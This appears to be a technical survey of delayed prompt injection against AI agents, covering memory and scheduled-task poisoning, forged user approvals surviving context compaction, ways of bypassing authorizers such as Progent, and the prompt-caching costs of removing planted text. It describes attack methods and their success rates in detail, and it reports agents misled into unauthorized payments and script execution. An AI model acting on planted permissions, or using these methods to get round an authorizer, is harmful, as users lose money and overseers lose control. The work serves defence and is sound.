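CarryoverBench, a benchmark from October 2026, has 101 attacks on a personal assistant. In 35 of them the harm is immediate, in 30 the planted text goes into a file of scheduled tasks, and in 36 it goes into a memory file. The assistant runs on Nanobot, an open-source harness that puts the memory file into the system prompt of every new conversation. Nanobot also runs the agent every 30 minutes with an instruction to carry out whatever the task file lists.

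After each planting, the researchers ran five more rounds, each with a fresh agent and an empty chat history. The table shows the number of attacks, out of 30 through scheduled tasks and 36 through memory.

| Model | Scheduled task: planted | Acted, round 1 | Acted, round 5 | Memory: planted | Acted, round 1 | Acted, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
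| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 11 | 13 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 16 | 15 |

For Qwen3-235B and the memory file, 24 of the 36 plantings succeeded, and the agent acted on the note in at least one round in 19 of those 24 cases. The overall success rate was therefore 19 out of 36, or 52.8%.

Xu and colleagues found no steady decay over the five rounds. Three of the models acted on fewer scheduled tasks by the end, but only by one or two out of 30. GPT-5.4's figures rest on just three planted notes and one planted task, which the agent carried out in every round except the fourth. The results were stable because the planted text is in a file that nobody changes and the chat history starts empty each time, so every round gives the model almost the same input. A thread lacks this stability because its context grows with every step.

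GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored little of the planted content, but they acted on nearly all of what they stored. The harness contributes to that high rate of action, since its system prompt tells the model to apply saved preferences without asking for confirmation. The three defences tested, which were warnings or permissions written in text, also worked mostly by reducing how much the models stored.

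An attack through a scheduled task can also do harm repeatedly. At the default interval, the agent wakes 48 times a day, and the planted task could run each time until someone deletes it. A timer triggers the task, so the attacker does not have to guess what the user will say.

Delayed attacks through memory succeeded less often than immediate attacks. On GPT-5.4, 8.3% of memory attacks succeeded, compared with 22.9% of immediate ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 38.9% and 60.0%. In threads, by contrast, delayed attacks succeeded more often than immediate ones. The difference is probably because a memory attack has to work twice, once when the model writes the note and again when it acts on it.

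### Time and topic

All five rounds of the memory test used the same follow-up request, which suited the planted note. Real users move between subjects, so the researchers also tried other requests after a single planting. When the follow-up repeated or paraphrased the original request, GLM-5 acted on four or five of six planted notes and Qwen3-235B on 15 or 16 of 28. When the follow-up asked for something different in the same field, or something unrelated, neither model acted on any of the notes.

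Planted notes did lose some of their effect in a second harness, Hermes. Qwen3-235B acted on 67% of them in the first round and on 25 to 33% in later ones. The notes remained in memory, but the agent found its earlier replies and the files it had sent, and concluded that the work was done. This accidental protection would not necessarily cover a request that did not look finished, such as a new invoice.

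Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues measured the influence of topic on a larger scale in *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026). They divided the attack into writing the memory, retrieving it in a new conversation and using it, and tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They placed the planted memories among harmless ones and let a separate model choose which to load. That model retrieved the planted memory in 90 to 98% of cases when the new request was related to it, and in 3 to 18% when the request was unrelated.

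The complete attack, from planting to harmful action, succeeded in 3 to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. Most of the variation came from the planting stage. When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.4 saved 97% of the planted memories that concerned agent actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. Each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts through its public web interface, but the researchers had picked those attacks from ones that had already worked.

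A longer gap between planting and questioning can help the attacker when a memory system selects notes by similarity. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (July 2026) used GPT-4o-mini and put zero, three or six ordinary turns between the planted content and the question. One system, which links all sessions in a graph, retrieved the planted content almost every time at all three gaps. In another system, the attack grew stronger as the gap increased, because the later turns concerned other subjects and left the planted note as one of the few entries relevant to the question.

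For the office assistant, the number of days between the planting of a false account number and the payment therefore matters less than whether the employee asks about the supplier again. A month of meetings and travel bookings doesn't remove the false number from memory.

### Storing and acting are separate events

A model that stores planted content may appear safe because no one has yet requested the action that the content affects. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested this with four isolated sessions. Each session started a new thread without the earlier conversation history, but the memory database and document collection remained. In the first session, the agent read a document with a false compliance rule that told it to copy outgoing email to an outside address. Two sessions of ordinary work followed. In the fourth, the user asked for a draft of a project email.

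Leong tested 29 versions of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in October 2026. Eighteen sent email to the attacker's address in at least one run, and seven did so in at least nine runs out of ten. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not store the planted rule. Planting was easy partly because the user asked the agent in the first session to find and save compliance rules.

GPT-5.4 stored the attacker's rule in all 40 runs but never sent the attacker anything. It sent no email at all, because the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the content of the email and asked the agent to send it, GPT-5.4 copied the attacker in all 20 runs. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also sent the attacker nothing in the first test, copied the attacker in 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively. A test can therefore make a compromised agent look resistant if its final request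 doesn't call for the relevant action.

A bug in an earlier version of the experiment shows that the stored text caused the harm. The faulty memory tool discarded the rule and kept only its label. GPT-5.1 sent email to the attacker in all 10 runs with the bug fixed, and in none when the bug was reintroduced the same day.

The harm is hard to notice when the agent does everything else correctly. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the supplier's. An imported note names a new recipient for travel refunds, the agent saves this as a rule, and somebody deletes the note. In a later session, the agent prepares a complete expense summary with the wrong recipient. In tests from November 2026, across four combinations of agent and model, rules that agents had retained from external content redirected 59% to 76% of later decisions. In an average of 56% of later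 sessions, the agent adopted the attacker's choice, completed the task and showed no other sign of trouble. These rates apply only to cases in which the agent had already stored the rule, and the first task had invited it to adopt a new working convention.

### Which resets remove planted content

Starting a new thread removes planted content that exists only in the old one, but not content the agent has saved, because the harness loads the same memory, skills and task list into the new thread. Compaction is an intermediate case because it shortens the thread without starting a new one.

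| Reset | Text from the old thread | Planted memory, skills and tasks | Source document |
|---|---|---|---|
| New request in the same thread | In context | Stored | Available |
| New thread, same storage | Gone | Stored | Available |
| New thread, storage emptied | Gone | Gone | Available |
| New thread, storage emptied, source deleted | Gone | Gone | Gone |

Li and colleagues tested the second row directly. They took cases in which the agent had stored planted content but not acted on it, and started a new thread without the attacker adding anything. On Qwen3.5-Plus, the share of instructions stored in memory that had succeeded at least once rose from 41.0% to 85.6%, and the share of corrupted facts rose from 60.7% to 94.3%. For skills the gains were only one to two points, partly because most of the corrupted facts there had already succeeded. A failed attack can therefore leave content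 in memory that succeeds in the next conversation, so a user who starts a new thread because the assistant behaved oddly may give the attack another chance.

Emptying the storage may not be enough while the agent can still reach the source document. In 1,480 of Leong's 2,520 attack runs on open-weight models, the agent searched the document collection again during an ordinary session and found the false rule a second time. When Leong removed the memory-recall tool, some models rebuilt the rule from the original document. In the supplier example, the assistant could find the false account number again by searching the mailbox for the invoice.

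Deleting an agent's entire memory also destroys its useful notes, so an operator would rather remove only what the attacker planted. *MemSecBench* (2026) includes this kind of selective repair in its 310 test cases, which follow a malicious memory from writing through harm to removal. Selective repair is difficult because planted content can multiply. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persistence, in which the agent retrieves the entry it first wrote, from propagation, in which later sessions copy the planted content into new entries. For example, an agent that pays the wrong account may record the payment, and that record then also contains the false account number.

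Skills can spread the damage further, since an agent may write new ones from its experience with old ones. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the agent's lost performance. Removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all. That second cleanup relied on complete knowledge of which skills were derived from which, which an operator has only if the system recorded the provenance of each entry when it was written.

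## When a summary replaces the conversation

Compaction removes the old thread from the context, as starting a new thread does, but a model first summarizes the old thread and the agent continues from that summary. Planted text survives if the summarizing model keeps it. How dangerous it is afterwards depends largely on whether it still appears to come from an outsider or now appears to come from the user.

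### How compaction works

A model accepts a limited amount of text per call and tends to reason worse as its context grows, so harnesses shorten long threads, a step called compaction. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses in July 2026 for *Harness Engineering* and found that seven start compaction when the thread passes a token threshold.

| Harness | Compaction starts | Kept alongside the summary |
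|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13,000 tokens below the usable context limit | Up to five files, restored afterwards |
| Gemini CLI | At half the model's token limit | Most recent 30% of the history |
| Hermes | At half the context, after subtracting room for the reply | First three messages and a recent portion |
| Pi | 16,384 tokens below the context limit | Most recent 20,000 tokens |
| OpenCode | At the input limit, less a reserve for output | Last two user turns |

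Once the thread passes the threshold, the harness sends it to a model with a fixed prompt to summarize it. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex sends the entire history. The harness then replaces the older messages with the summary, and the agent continues. At the next compaction, the summarizing model reads the first summary along with the messages added since.

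Most harnesses store the full transcript but don't reread it for each new summary. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, with Claude Fable 5, reading 800,000 tokens of history and writing a 100,000-token summary would cost $13, and the writing alone would take about 26 minutes. The agent would have to repeat this for each user request.

Developers can also leave compaction to the model provider. In the method described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes a summary on Anthropic's servers, and the developer's code puts it at the start of the message list. Developers can keep recent turns word for word and replace the default summarizing prompt. OpenAI returns an encrypted item, so an operator can't check it for planted text.

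Some tools select messages instead of summarizing them. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that keeps every user message and picks the most useful of the others. A selected message should still have its original role, whereas a summary mixes text from the user, the model and the tools into one new message that needs its own role.

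Most harnesses give the summary the user role. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions recorded in November 2026, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. In every one, the summary went into the thread as a user message. The Codex figure covers compaction on the user's own machine, not on OpenAI's servers. The code of eight more harnesses, including Gemini CLI and OpenHands, also inserts the summary as a user message.

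The office assistant's thread starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per step, so a harness that compacts at half of a million-token context would do so at around step 500. Suppose the employee keeps the thread open for weeks and asks for the payment after compaction. By then, a summary under the user role has replaced the supplier's document, which had been in the context under the tool role since step 3. The summary may include a line about the supplier's bank details.

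### Whether planted text washes out

Compaction loses a lot of information, so it might lose planted text too. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into a context and had Anthropic's service compact it, telling the service that the result would only be used to check whether a given item was in the set. Answers after compaction were not much better than guessing, and they used a control experiment to trace the errors to the compaction.

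A summarizing model follows a prompt that specifies what to keep, and the details an attacker plants are often of that kind. For example, an attacker might plant a new account number for a supplier, which a good summary of office work should include. Claude Code's prompts include instructions to keep names, numbers and dates exactly. Pi's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences and, according to *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), includes a request for "any constraints, preferences, or requirements mentioned by user".

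Fei and colleagues measured how often summaries retained an attacker's account number. They took banking tasks from AgentDojo, with an injected instruction to send money to the attacker, and had GPT-4o-mini summarize the results using 18 prompts that ship with eleven harnesses. The account number appeared in 8% of summaries made with the prompt from Cline, an open-source coding agent, and in 85% of those made with one of Claude Code's eight prompts. With Claude Code's default prompt, it appeared in 26 of 40 summaries.

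GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and newer, more capable models lose fewer details when they summarize, including the attacker's. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 kept the number in 79 of 80 banking summaries, and Claude Opus 5.5 kept it in 19 of 20 live Claude Code sessions.

Longer sessions did not reliably remove the number either. When the same team added up to 64 unrelated tool calls before or after the planted text, the number survived about as often as without them, or more often, under Claude Code's default prompt. It survived less often only under a prompt that limited the summary to 2,000 words.

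In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026), who works at the security company Pixee, compacted 54 conversations five times in a row. Every planted claim in the first summary was still in the fifth, and no claim that the first compaction dropped came back.

Compaction can also remove text that protects the agent. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) cites *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), a study in which agents took prohibited actions after compaction dropped a safety rule. A single compaction could therefore keep the supplier's false account number and lose the operator's rule about confirming new bank details.

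### Flattened and typed roles

To attribute text correctly, a summarizing model has to be able to tell who wrote it. In October 2026 Dabirsiaghi compared two ways of giving the model a conversation. Some harnesses keep each message separate and store its role in a field that the message's text cannot change. Others flatten the conversation into a single string, with text labels marking where the user's words end and a tool result begins. In the harnesses Dabirsiaghi tested, the flattening code did not neutralize imitation labels inside tool results, so a web page could include text that looked exactly like a user message.

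Dabirsiaghi planted the same forged approval, a statement that the user had already agreed to something, in a tool result. He then ran each harness's real summarizing prompt on three models, five times each. A run counted as a successful attack if the summary attributed the approval to the user.

| Input to the summarizer | Harness | Approval attributed to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened string | Pi, OpenCode, Aider | 15 of 15 each |
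| Flattened string | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
| Flattened string | Cline | 13 of 15 |
| Separate role fields | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each |

The harnesses also differ in their prompts, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that flattening is the cause. A second test, on Pi, gives stronger evidence. The summary attributed the approval to the user in 87% of runs with the imitation label and in 6% when the same words had no label. In another batch on Pi, with 72 runs per model, the rates for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu were 69%, 68% and 67%. Such close agreement among three unrelated models makes it unlikely that the weakness is in the models.

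Warning the summarizer helped only a little. Gemini CLI's prompt includes a rule against following instructions in the history. When Dabirsiaghi applied that prompt to a flattened conversation, the rule lowered the rate by 7 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model, but left it at 46% or more. The rule doesn't help the summarizer identify who wrote the planted text. Because the summarizer's job includes recording what the user has approved, it could still record a planted approval as the user's.

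With separate role fields, Codex's summaries still contained the planted approval in nearly every run, but as something the agent had read in a document. The harness had preserved the text's provenance, the record of who wrote it, for the summarizer. Dabirsiaghi reported the flaw to the maintainers of all five flattening harnesses. One remedy is to neutralize imitation labels before flattening, and another is to compare the finished summary with the user's real messages in code.

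### From a false approval to an action

An agent that believes the user approved something doesn't always act on that belief, so Dabirsiaghi tested the whole attack by running Pi with GPT-5.6-luna in an isolated environment, with a scripted user who wanted failing tests fixed. The agent fetched a setup guide, inspected the installation script the guide recommended, and declined to run it without permission. The user then compacted the conversation and asked what was next. The attacked sessions used the same guide as the clean ones, plus one forged line.

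After compaction, the agent ran the script in 3 of 6 attacked sessions and in none of 5 clean ones. A sixth clean session was excluded because the agent had run the script before any compaction. Eleven sessions are too few to rule out chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.18), but the logs show how the attack worked. In one session, the summary kept the agent's concerns about the script but also stated that the user had now approved it. The agent ran the script two seconds after the user's next message.

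The wording of that message made a large difference. A bare "ok" led to no executions in three trials, although the summary contained the false approval in two of them. In the matched-pairs experiment, however, short closing remarks were the strongest triggers. These results don't conflict, because a planted instruction already specifies an action and needs only a cue, while a planted permission has an effect only when the agent is already looking for something to do.

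In staged runs on GPT-5.6-terra, Dabirsiaghi gave the summary to a simple agent with no approval prompts. The agent carried out the command in 5 of 5 runs when the summarized conversation was about 26,000 tokens, and in 2 of 5 at both 112,000 and 263,000 tokens. The summary attributed the approval to the user every time. Four other flattening harnesses, tested on sessions of about 300,000 tokens, executed the command in 4, 1, 1 and 1 of 5 runs. The harness with 4 was OpenHands, which cuts each event to 500 characters, so its summarizer read only about 63,000 tokens. Execution rates were mostly 20 to 40% in conversations long enough to need compaction.

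The rate fell in longer conversations because the approval became one line in a longer summary, not because the agent detected the forgery. The rates were the same, 5 of 5 and 2 of 5, when the approval was in a real user message. Placing the forged text near the end of a long conversation raised the rate to 4 of 5, probably because summarizers describe recent events in more detail.

The best protection in these tests was a record of the agent's doubts. When the conversation included a thorough inspection and a reasoned refusal, and the summary had room for them, the agent ran the command in 1 of 40 attacked runs. A command that would have stolen credentials never ran in the live tests, even when the agent believed the user had approved it. Claude Opus 5 refused to summarize the attacked conversation in 10 of 18 attempts, so all the execution results come from OpenAI models, which now have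 successors.

### False permissions without an attacker

Summarizing models sometimes invent permissions even when no outsider is involved. Chu gave two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, office and coding tasks with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do, and compared their summaries with the ledger. On new tasks, 0.1% of Qwen's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss's contained an approval that the ledger did not support. The true rates may be higher, because readers checked only the summaries that a rule-based filter flagged.

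Of the 42 false approvals that Chu traced on new tasks, 21 followed a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything, and 18 followed an approval that had since been withdrawn. The first kind is the closest parallel to an injection, because in both the summarizer turns a statement from someone without authority into a permission.

These sentences affected what the agents did. When Chu replaced the false approval with neutral filler and replayed the next stage of each task, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Larger models have similar problems in training. Chu cites OpenAI reports that 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data, and that OpenAI later reduced the rate.

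### A summary in the user's place

A harness with separate role fields can still lose track of who wrote what when it replaces the conversation with a summary. Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code give the summarizer correctly labelled messages, then put the summary into the thread as a user message. The agent may be able to tell that the message is a summary, but a program that looks up the user's latest request will find the summary instead.

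An authorizer is a component outside the agent that decides which tool calls are permitted. Progent, the one that Fei and colleagues studied most closely, uses a model to turn the user's request into a policy listing the tools the agent may use and the values it may give them. A separate program then checks every call against the policy. If the user asks only for a list of March's spending, the policy permits no transfers, so an injected instruction to send money fails even if the agent tries to follow it.

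In one of their banking examples, Progent blocks such a transfer and the agent moves on. The session compacts, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. When Progent next reads the latest user message, it finds the summary and writes a policy that permits one transfer, to the attacker's account. (Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request, because a policy fixed at the start of a session blocks much of the user's later work.)

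To test whether the summary or its position was the cause, they kept the banking conversations the same and varied what was in the thread when Progent wrote its next policy. In each case the user had just asked the agent to continue. A policy counted as expanded if it permitted an action, or a value such as a recipient, that the previous policy had not.

| What the thread contained | Policy expanded | Policy included the attacker's account |
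|---|---|---|
| Request to continue, without a summary | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Summary as a user message, injected text removed | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Full summary as a user message | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Same summary, as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The same injected text expanded the policy in 70% of cases under the user label but had no effect under the tool label. Even a summary without injected text (third row) led to broader permissions in more than half of the cases, because it describes a lot of work and the policy model treats all of it as requested.

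Across 100 pairs of tasks and injections, the attacker's action succeeded 31 times under Progent after compaction and 33 times with no authorizer. GPT-4o-mini was both the agent and the summarizer, and GPT-4o wrote the policies. Both models are several generations old, and stronger summarizers handled the injected instructions much better.

The user label also affects the agent directly. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, the agent made the attacker's transfer in 34 of 64 runs when the summary was a user message, and in 5 of 64 when it was a tool result between delimiters. Other checks had the same weakness. AlignmentCheck, an auditing tool that compares an agent's actions with the user's request, allowed the transfer in 2 of 40 cases before compaction, and in 42 of 180 cases after compaction where the summary had kept the attacker's account. In October 2026 OpenAI changed Codex's reviewer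 to treat summaries as the assistant's text.

A summary that omits the attacker's account number reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The policy model would have to guess the number, and Fei and colleagues bound the probability of a correct guess by ℓ² × 2^−*h*, where ℓ is the length of the policy in characters and *h* is the number's unpredictability in bits. For 16 random digits and a 2,000-character policy, that is at most four in ten billion. None of the 918 summaries that lost the attacker's details led to a policy that included them. But 78 of 410 banking policies written from such summaries still allowed the attacker's transfer, because they permitted payments to any recipient. When the team ran the agent under policies like these, it made the transfer in 26 of 80 runs, each time after rereading the hostile record, which contained the number.

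### Instructions and plain data

Current summarizers usually flag injected instructions as suspicious. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did so in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, and this nearly always prevented those details from reaching the policy.

Models do not flag a corrupted fact in this way. Fei and colleagues tested sessions with two requests, much like the office assistant's. The user asked what a document contained, the session compacted, and the user then asked the agent to act on the document. When the document contained an injected instruction, both models flagged it in all 79 summaries that kept it, and the new policy included the attacker's account or address in 9 of those 79 cases. When the document presented the same details as plain data, the models flagged them in none of 80 cases, and the policy included them in 55.

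In those sessions, the user had left the details to the document. In another test, the user stated the landlord's account number at the start, and a forged notice later presented a different one as ordinary data. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies written from the summary allowed payment to the forged account in 290 of 320 cases with GPT-4o as the policy model, and in 189 of 320 with GPT-5.5. Policies written from the user's own messages never allowed it. The summary listed both numbers and was a user message, so both appeared to come from the user. When GPT-5.4-mini acted on the summary under a policy written from it, it paid the forged account in 33 of 80 runs.

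A small live test in Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, gave a similar result. When a rent notice contained only a field with the attacker's account, every summary that kept the number presented it without comment as the notice's rent account. In 4 of 5 sessions, the resulting policy allowed the agent to redirect the rent.

### The limit on checking text

A better summarizer could keep the user's account number separate from the one in the notice, but it could not always tell a forged notice from a genuine one. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on how well any system could do so from text alone.

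Let *t* be all the text that a checking system reads, including one record with an account number in it. Let *P*_L be the probability distribution of *t* when a legitimate source wrote the record, and *P*_A the distribution when an attacker did. For a checking system π, let *p*_L(π) be the probability that it allows a payment to that account in the legitimate case, and *p*_A(π) the probability in the attacker's case. Theorem 1 states that

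*p*_L(π) − *p*_A(π) ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no texts in common. The difference between genuine and forged text limits how much more often a checker that sees only text can allow genuine records than forged ones.

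The limit holds because the checker's probability of allowing the payment depends only on *t*, so *p*_L and *p*_A are averages of the same function over two distributions. Since that function lies between 0 and 1, its averages cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between the distributions. A checker can reach the limit by allowing a payment exactly when the text is more likely to be genuine than forged. But building that checker would require knowing both distributions, and a company doesn't know how its future attackers will write.

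Suppose suppliers send the office assistant's company notices of new bank details, and the checker must decide whether to allow a payment to the new account. If forged notices follow the same format as genuine ones and contain equally plausible numbers, the distance is 0, so a checker that accepts 95% of genuine notices also accepts 95% of forged ones. Knowing the old account number doesn't help, because a genuine notice of a change would contradict it too.

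Suppose the forgers are careless, and an odd phrase appears in 30% of their notices but only 5% of genuine ones. If nothing else differs, the distance is 0.25. A checker that rejects every notice with the phrase accepts 95% of genuine notices and 70% of forgeries, and no checker can achieve a larger gap. To cut the share of forgeries it accepts to 10%, it would also have to reject most of the notices without the phrase, and would then accept only about 14% of genuine ones.

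An injected instruction is easier to catch because real notices of bank details don't contain instructions for an AI model, so the two distributions barely overlap. A company can't learn from the theorem how skilled the forgers targeting it are, and many real forgeries contain mistakes. But the attacker chooses the wording and can keep improving it, while the company has to keep accepting genuine notices.

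The limit already applies before compaction, since genuine and forged notices reach the agent through the same tool. Compaction removes the separation between documents and the user's own messages. If the employee typed the supplier's account number into the request, an authorizer that reads the employee's original words can require the payment to go to that account. The witnessed-request gate that Fei and colleagues propose gives the authorizer those words but not the summary. If the employee only asks for payment to the account on file, the original words contain no number to check the payment against. The company then needs evidence from outside the text, such as a digital signature on the notice or a call to a phone number it already had for the supplier.

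## Prompt caching and the incentive to keep old context

A harness could delete the supplier's document as soon as the assistant has written its summary, without waiting for compaction and long before the payment at step 40. Harnesses usually leave such text in place, partly because of price. Model providers charge much less for text they have recently processed, but only if everything before that text stays the same.

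### What the provider stores

As a model reads a context, it computes intermediate numbers for each token, called key-value states, and uses them to process later tokens. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the states for the beginning of one request and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. OpenAI notes in its guide to prompt caching that the cache holds these states, not the text itself.

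The stored states for a token depend only on that token and the tokens before it. Adding text to the end of a context therefore leaves all the stored states valid. Changing text in the middle invalidates the states for everything after it, because the model computed them from the old text. *KVEraser* (2026), a study of erasing text from a cached context, describes these later states as contaminated by the deleted passage. The exact remedy is to recompute them all, so the computation needed for a deletion depends mostly on how much text follows the deleted passage, not on the passage's length.

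Providers therefore reuse stored states only for an exact match that starts at the first token. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the order as tool definitions, then the system prompt, then messages, so the model has to process the whole context again if a developer rewrites one tool's description. If the harness alters a message, the model has to reprocess only that message and everything after it.

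By default, Anthropic's stored states expire five minutes after their last use, and OpenAI's expire after at least 30 minutes for models from GPT-5.6 on. Expiry does not remove planted text, because the harness still has the thread and sends all of it with the next request. Neither company lets customers clear the cache manually, but an operator cleaning up after an injection doesn't need to. Once the harness has removed the planted text, later requests from that thread no longer match the stored states that include it.

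### What reading and writing cost

The table gives prices as multiples of the ordinary input price. Writing means processing text and storing the resulting states, and reading means reusing them.

| Provider | Minimum lifetime | Writing | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 minutes | 1.25 | 0.1 on most models, 0.05 on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 0.025 on Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Anthropic | 1 hour | 2 | Same |
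| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | 30 minutes | 1.25 | 0.1 on most models, 0.05 on GPT-6.2 Astra and three others |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | 12 hours | 2.5 | Same |

According to Google's *Context caching*, Gemini models from 2.5 on cache automatically, without a guaranteed saving, and developers who want a guaranteed saving can create a cache explicitly. Google Cloud bills the tokens used to create a cache at the ordinary input price and adds a storage charge for explicit caches.

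To see what these prices mean for an agent, suppose it runs a longer session than the office assistant's, with an opening of *s* = 20,000 tokens, *m* = 2,000 new tokens per step and *n* = 50 calls. By the formula given earlier for the agent loop, the model reads 3,450,000 tokens.

With caching, the model writes each token once and reads it from the cache on every later call. If writing costs *w* and reading costs *r*, the session costs

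*w*[*s* + (*n* − 1)*m*] + *r*[(*n* − 1)*s* + *m*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2]

The first bracket comes to 118,000 tokens and the second to 3,332,000. At *w* = 1.25 and *r* = 0.1, the session's input costs as much as 480,700 tokens of ordinary input, about 14% of the uncached price. On Claude Fable 5.2, where ordinary input costs $8 per million tokens, it costs $3.85 with caching and $27.60 without.

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from prompt caching in more than 500 sessions of a web research agent. Caching cut costs by 41 to 80%, depending on the model, and the wait for the first word of a reply by 6 to 31%. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors.

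### Removing one planted block

Suppose that at call 30 the harness discovers planted text in the 2,000 tokens that step 10 added. The context is now 78,000 tokens long, and the provider cached 76,000 of them at call 29. If the harness keeps the context unchanged, the call costs 7,600 for reading the cached tokens and 2,500 for writing the newest step, or 10,100 in total.

If the harness deletes the block, only the 38,000 tokens before it still match the cache. Reading those costs 3,800. The 38,000 tokens after the block must be processed again and written to the cache, which costs 47,500, so the call costs 51,300 in total. The table repeats the calculation at the other read prices, with the write price kept at 1.25.

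| Read price | Example models | Whole session, no removal | Call 30, no removal | Call 30, block removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | | 3,450,000 | 78,000 | 76,000 |
| 0.1 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 | 480,700 | 10,100 | 51,300 |
| 0.05 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra | 314,100 | 6,300 | 49,400 |
| 0.025 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 230,800 | 4,400 | 48,450 |

On Claude Fable 5.2, removing one block makes call 30 eleven times as expensive, but it adds only about 34 cents to the session after subtracting the savings from slightly shorter context in later calls. Anyone who knew the block would misdirect a payment would accept that cost.

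The figures are for a harness that also marks the spot just before the deleted block. Anthropic stores states only at marked positions, and from each mark it searches back at most 20 blocks for an earlier entry. Nineteen steps of tool calls and results take up at least 38 blocks, so if the harness marked only the end of the thread, the search would miss the older entry and the call would cost 95,000.

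The price also depends on when the removal happens. If the harness had caught the block right after the model first read it and deleted it at call 12, the call would have cost 6,300, slightly less than the 6,500 for keeping it, because almost nothing came after the block. A delayed injection is designed to have no visible effect that early, so an operator is likely to discover it late, when removal costs most. Removing a block also saves money after a pause long enough for the stored states to expire, because the next call then has to process the entire context at the write price anyway, and a shorter context costs less.

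Without such a discovery, a harness that optimizes only for price will almost never delete a single old block. Keeping the 2,000 tokens costs 200 per call at a read price of 0.1, while deleting them at call 30 costs 41,400 in recomputation. The deletion therefore pays for itself after 207 calls, or after 882 calls at Claude Fable 5.2's read price.

The incentive to keep old context has grown as cached reads have become cheaper. When OpenAI introduced prompt caching for GPT-4o, cached text cost half the ordinary price, and there was no separate charge for writing to the cache. At those prices, call 30 would have cost 40,000 with the thread unchanged and 57,000 with the block removed, or 43% more. On GPT-6.2 Astra, removing the block makes the call nearly eight times as expensive.

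### Cleaning at every step

An operator who doesn't know which block is planted might prefer to screen the thread before each call and edit whatever looks suspicious. If each screening changes something near the start of the thread, only the opening stays cached. The fifty calls then cost about 3,190,000 at a read price of 0.1, which is 8% less than without caching.

Regular editing can cost less if the harness edits each piece of text once, soon after it arrives, and always produces the same result. *ModHarness-RL* (2026) tested a program that shortens an agent's history in a repeatable way, so earlier turns stay identical unless the program edits them. The cache supplied 58 to 72% of the tokens, compared with 64 to 95% for a harness that only appended. But the contexts were shorter, and in three of four comparisons the model processed fewer uncached tokens, by up to 35%. The agents ran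 on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and the program was designed to save space. A security filter could follow the same schedule, but it would have to recognise planted text on arrival.

A result from Lumer and colleagues seems to weaken the incentive to keep old context. On every model, caching only the system prompt saved within about three percentage points of what caching the full conversation saved, and on GPT-4o it was also much faster. If this held generally, a harness could edit its history freely and lose almost none of the savings.

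That result probably doesn't generalize. Their system prompt was 10,000 tokens long, and they explain that the conversation was small by comparison. In the fifty-call session, the growing conversation accounts for most of the input, and caching only the opening would cost 2,573,000, more than five times as much as caching everything. So the incentive to leave history unchanged is strongest in long sessions, where planted text also has the most time to be triggered.

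### Append-only design

Because of these prices, developers have adopted the rule of adding to the end of the context and never rewriting what came before. An influential statement of the rule is *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), from Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent. Ji reported that a typical Manus task took about 50 tool calls and that the agent read about 100 tokens for every one it wrote. Ji called the share of input served from the cache "the single most important metric for a production-stage AI agent" and advised developers not to modify earlier actions or observations. OpenAI also advises developers in its current guide to append new messages instead of rewriting earlier turns.

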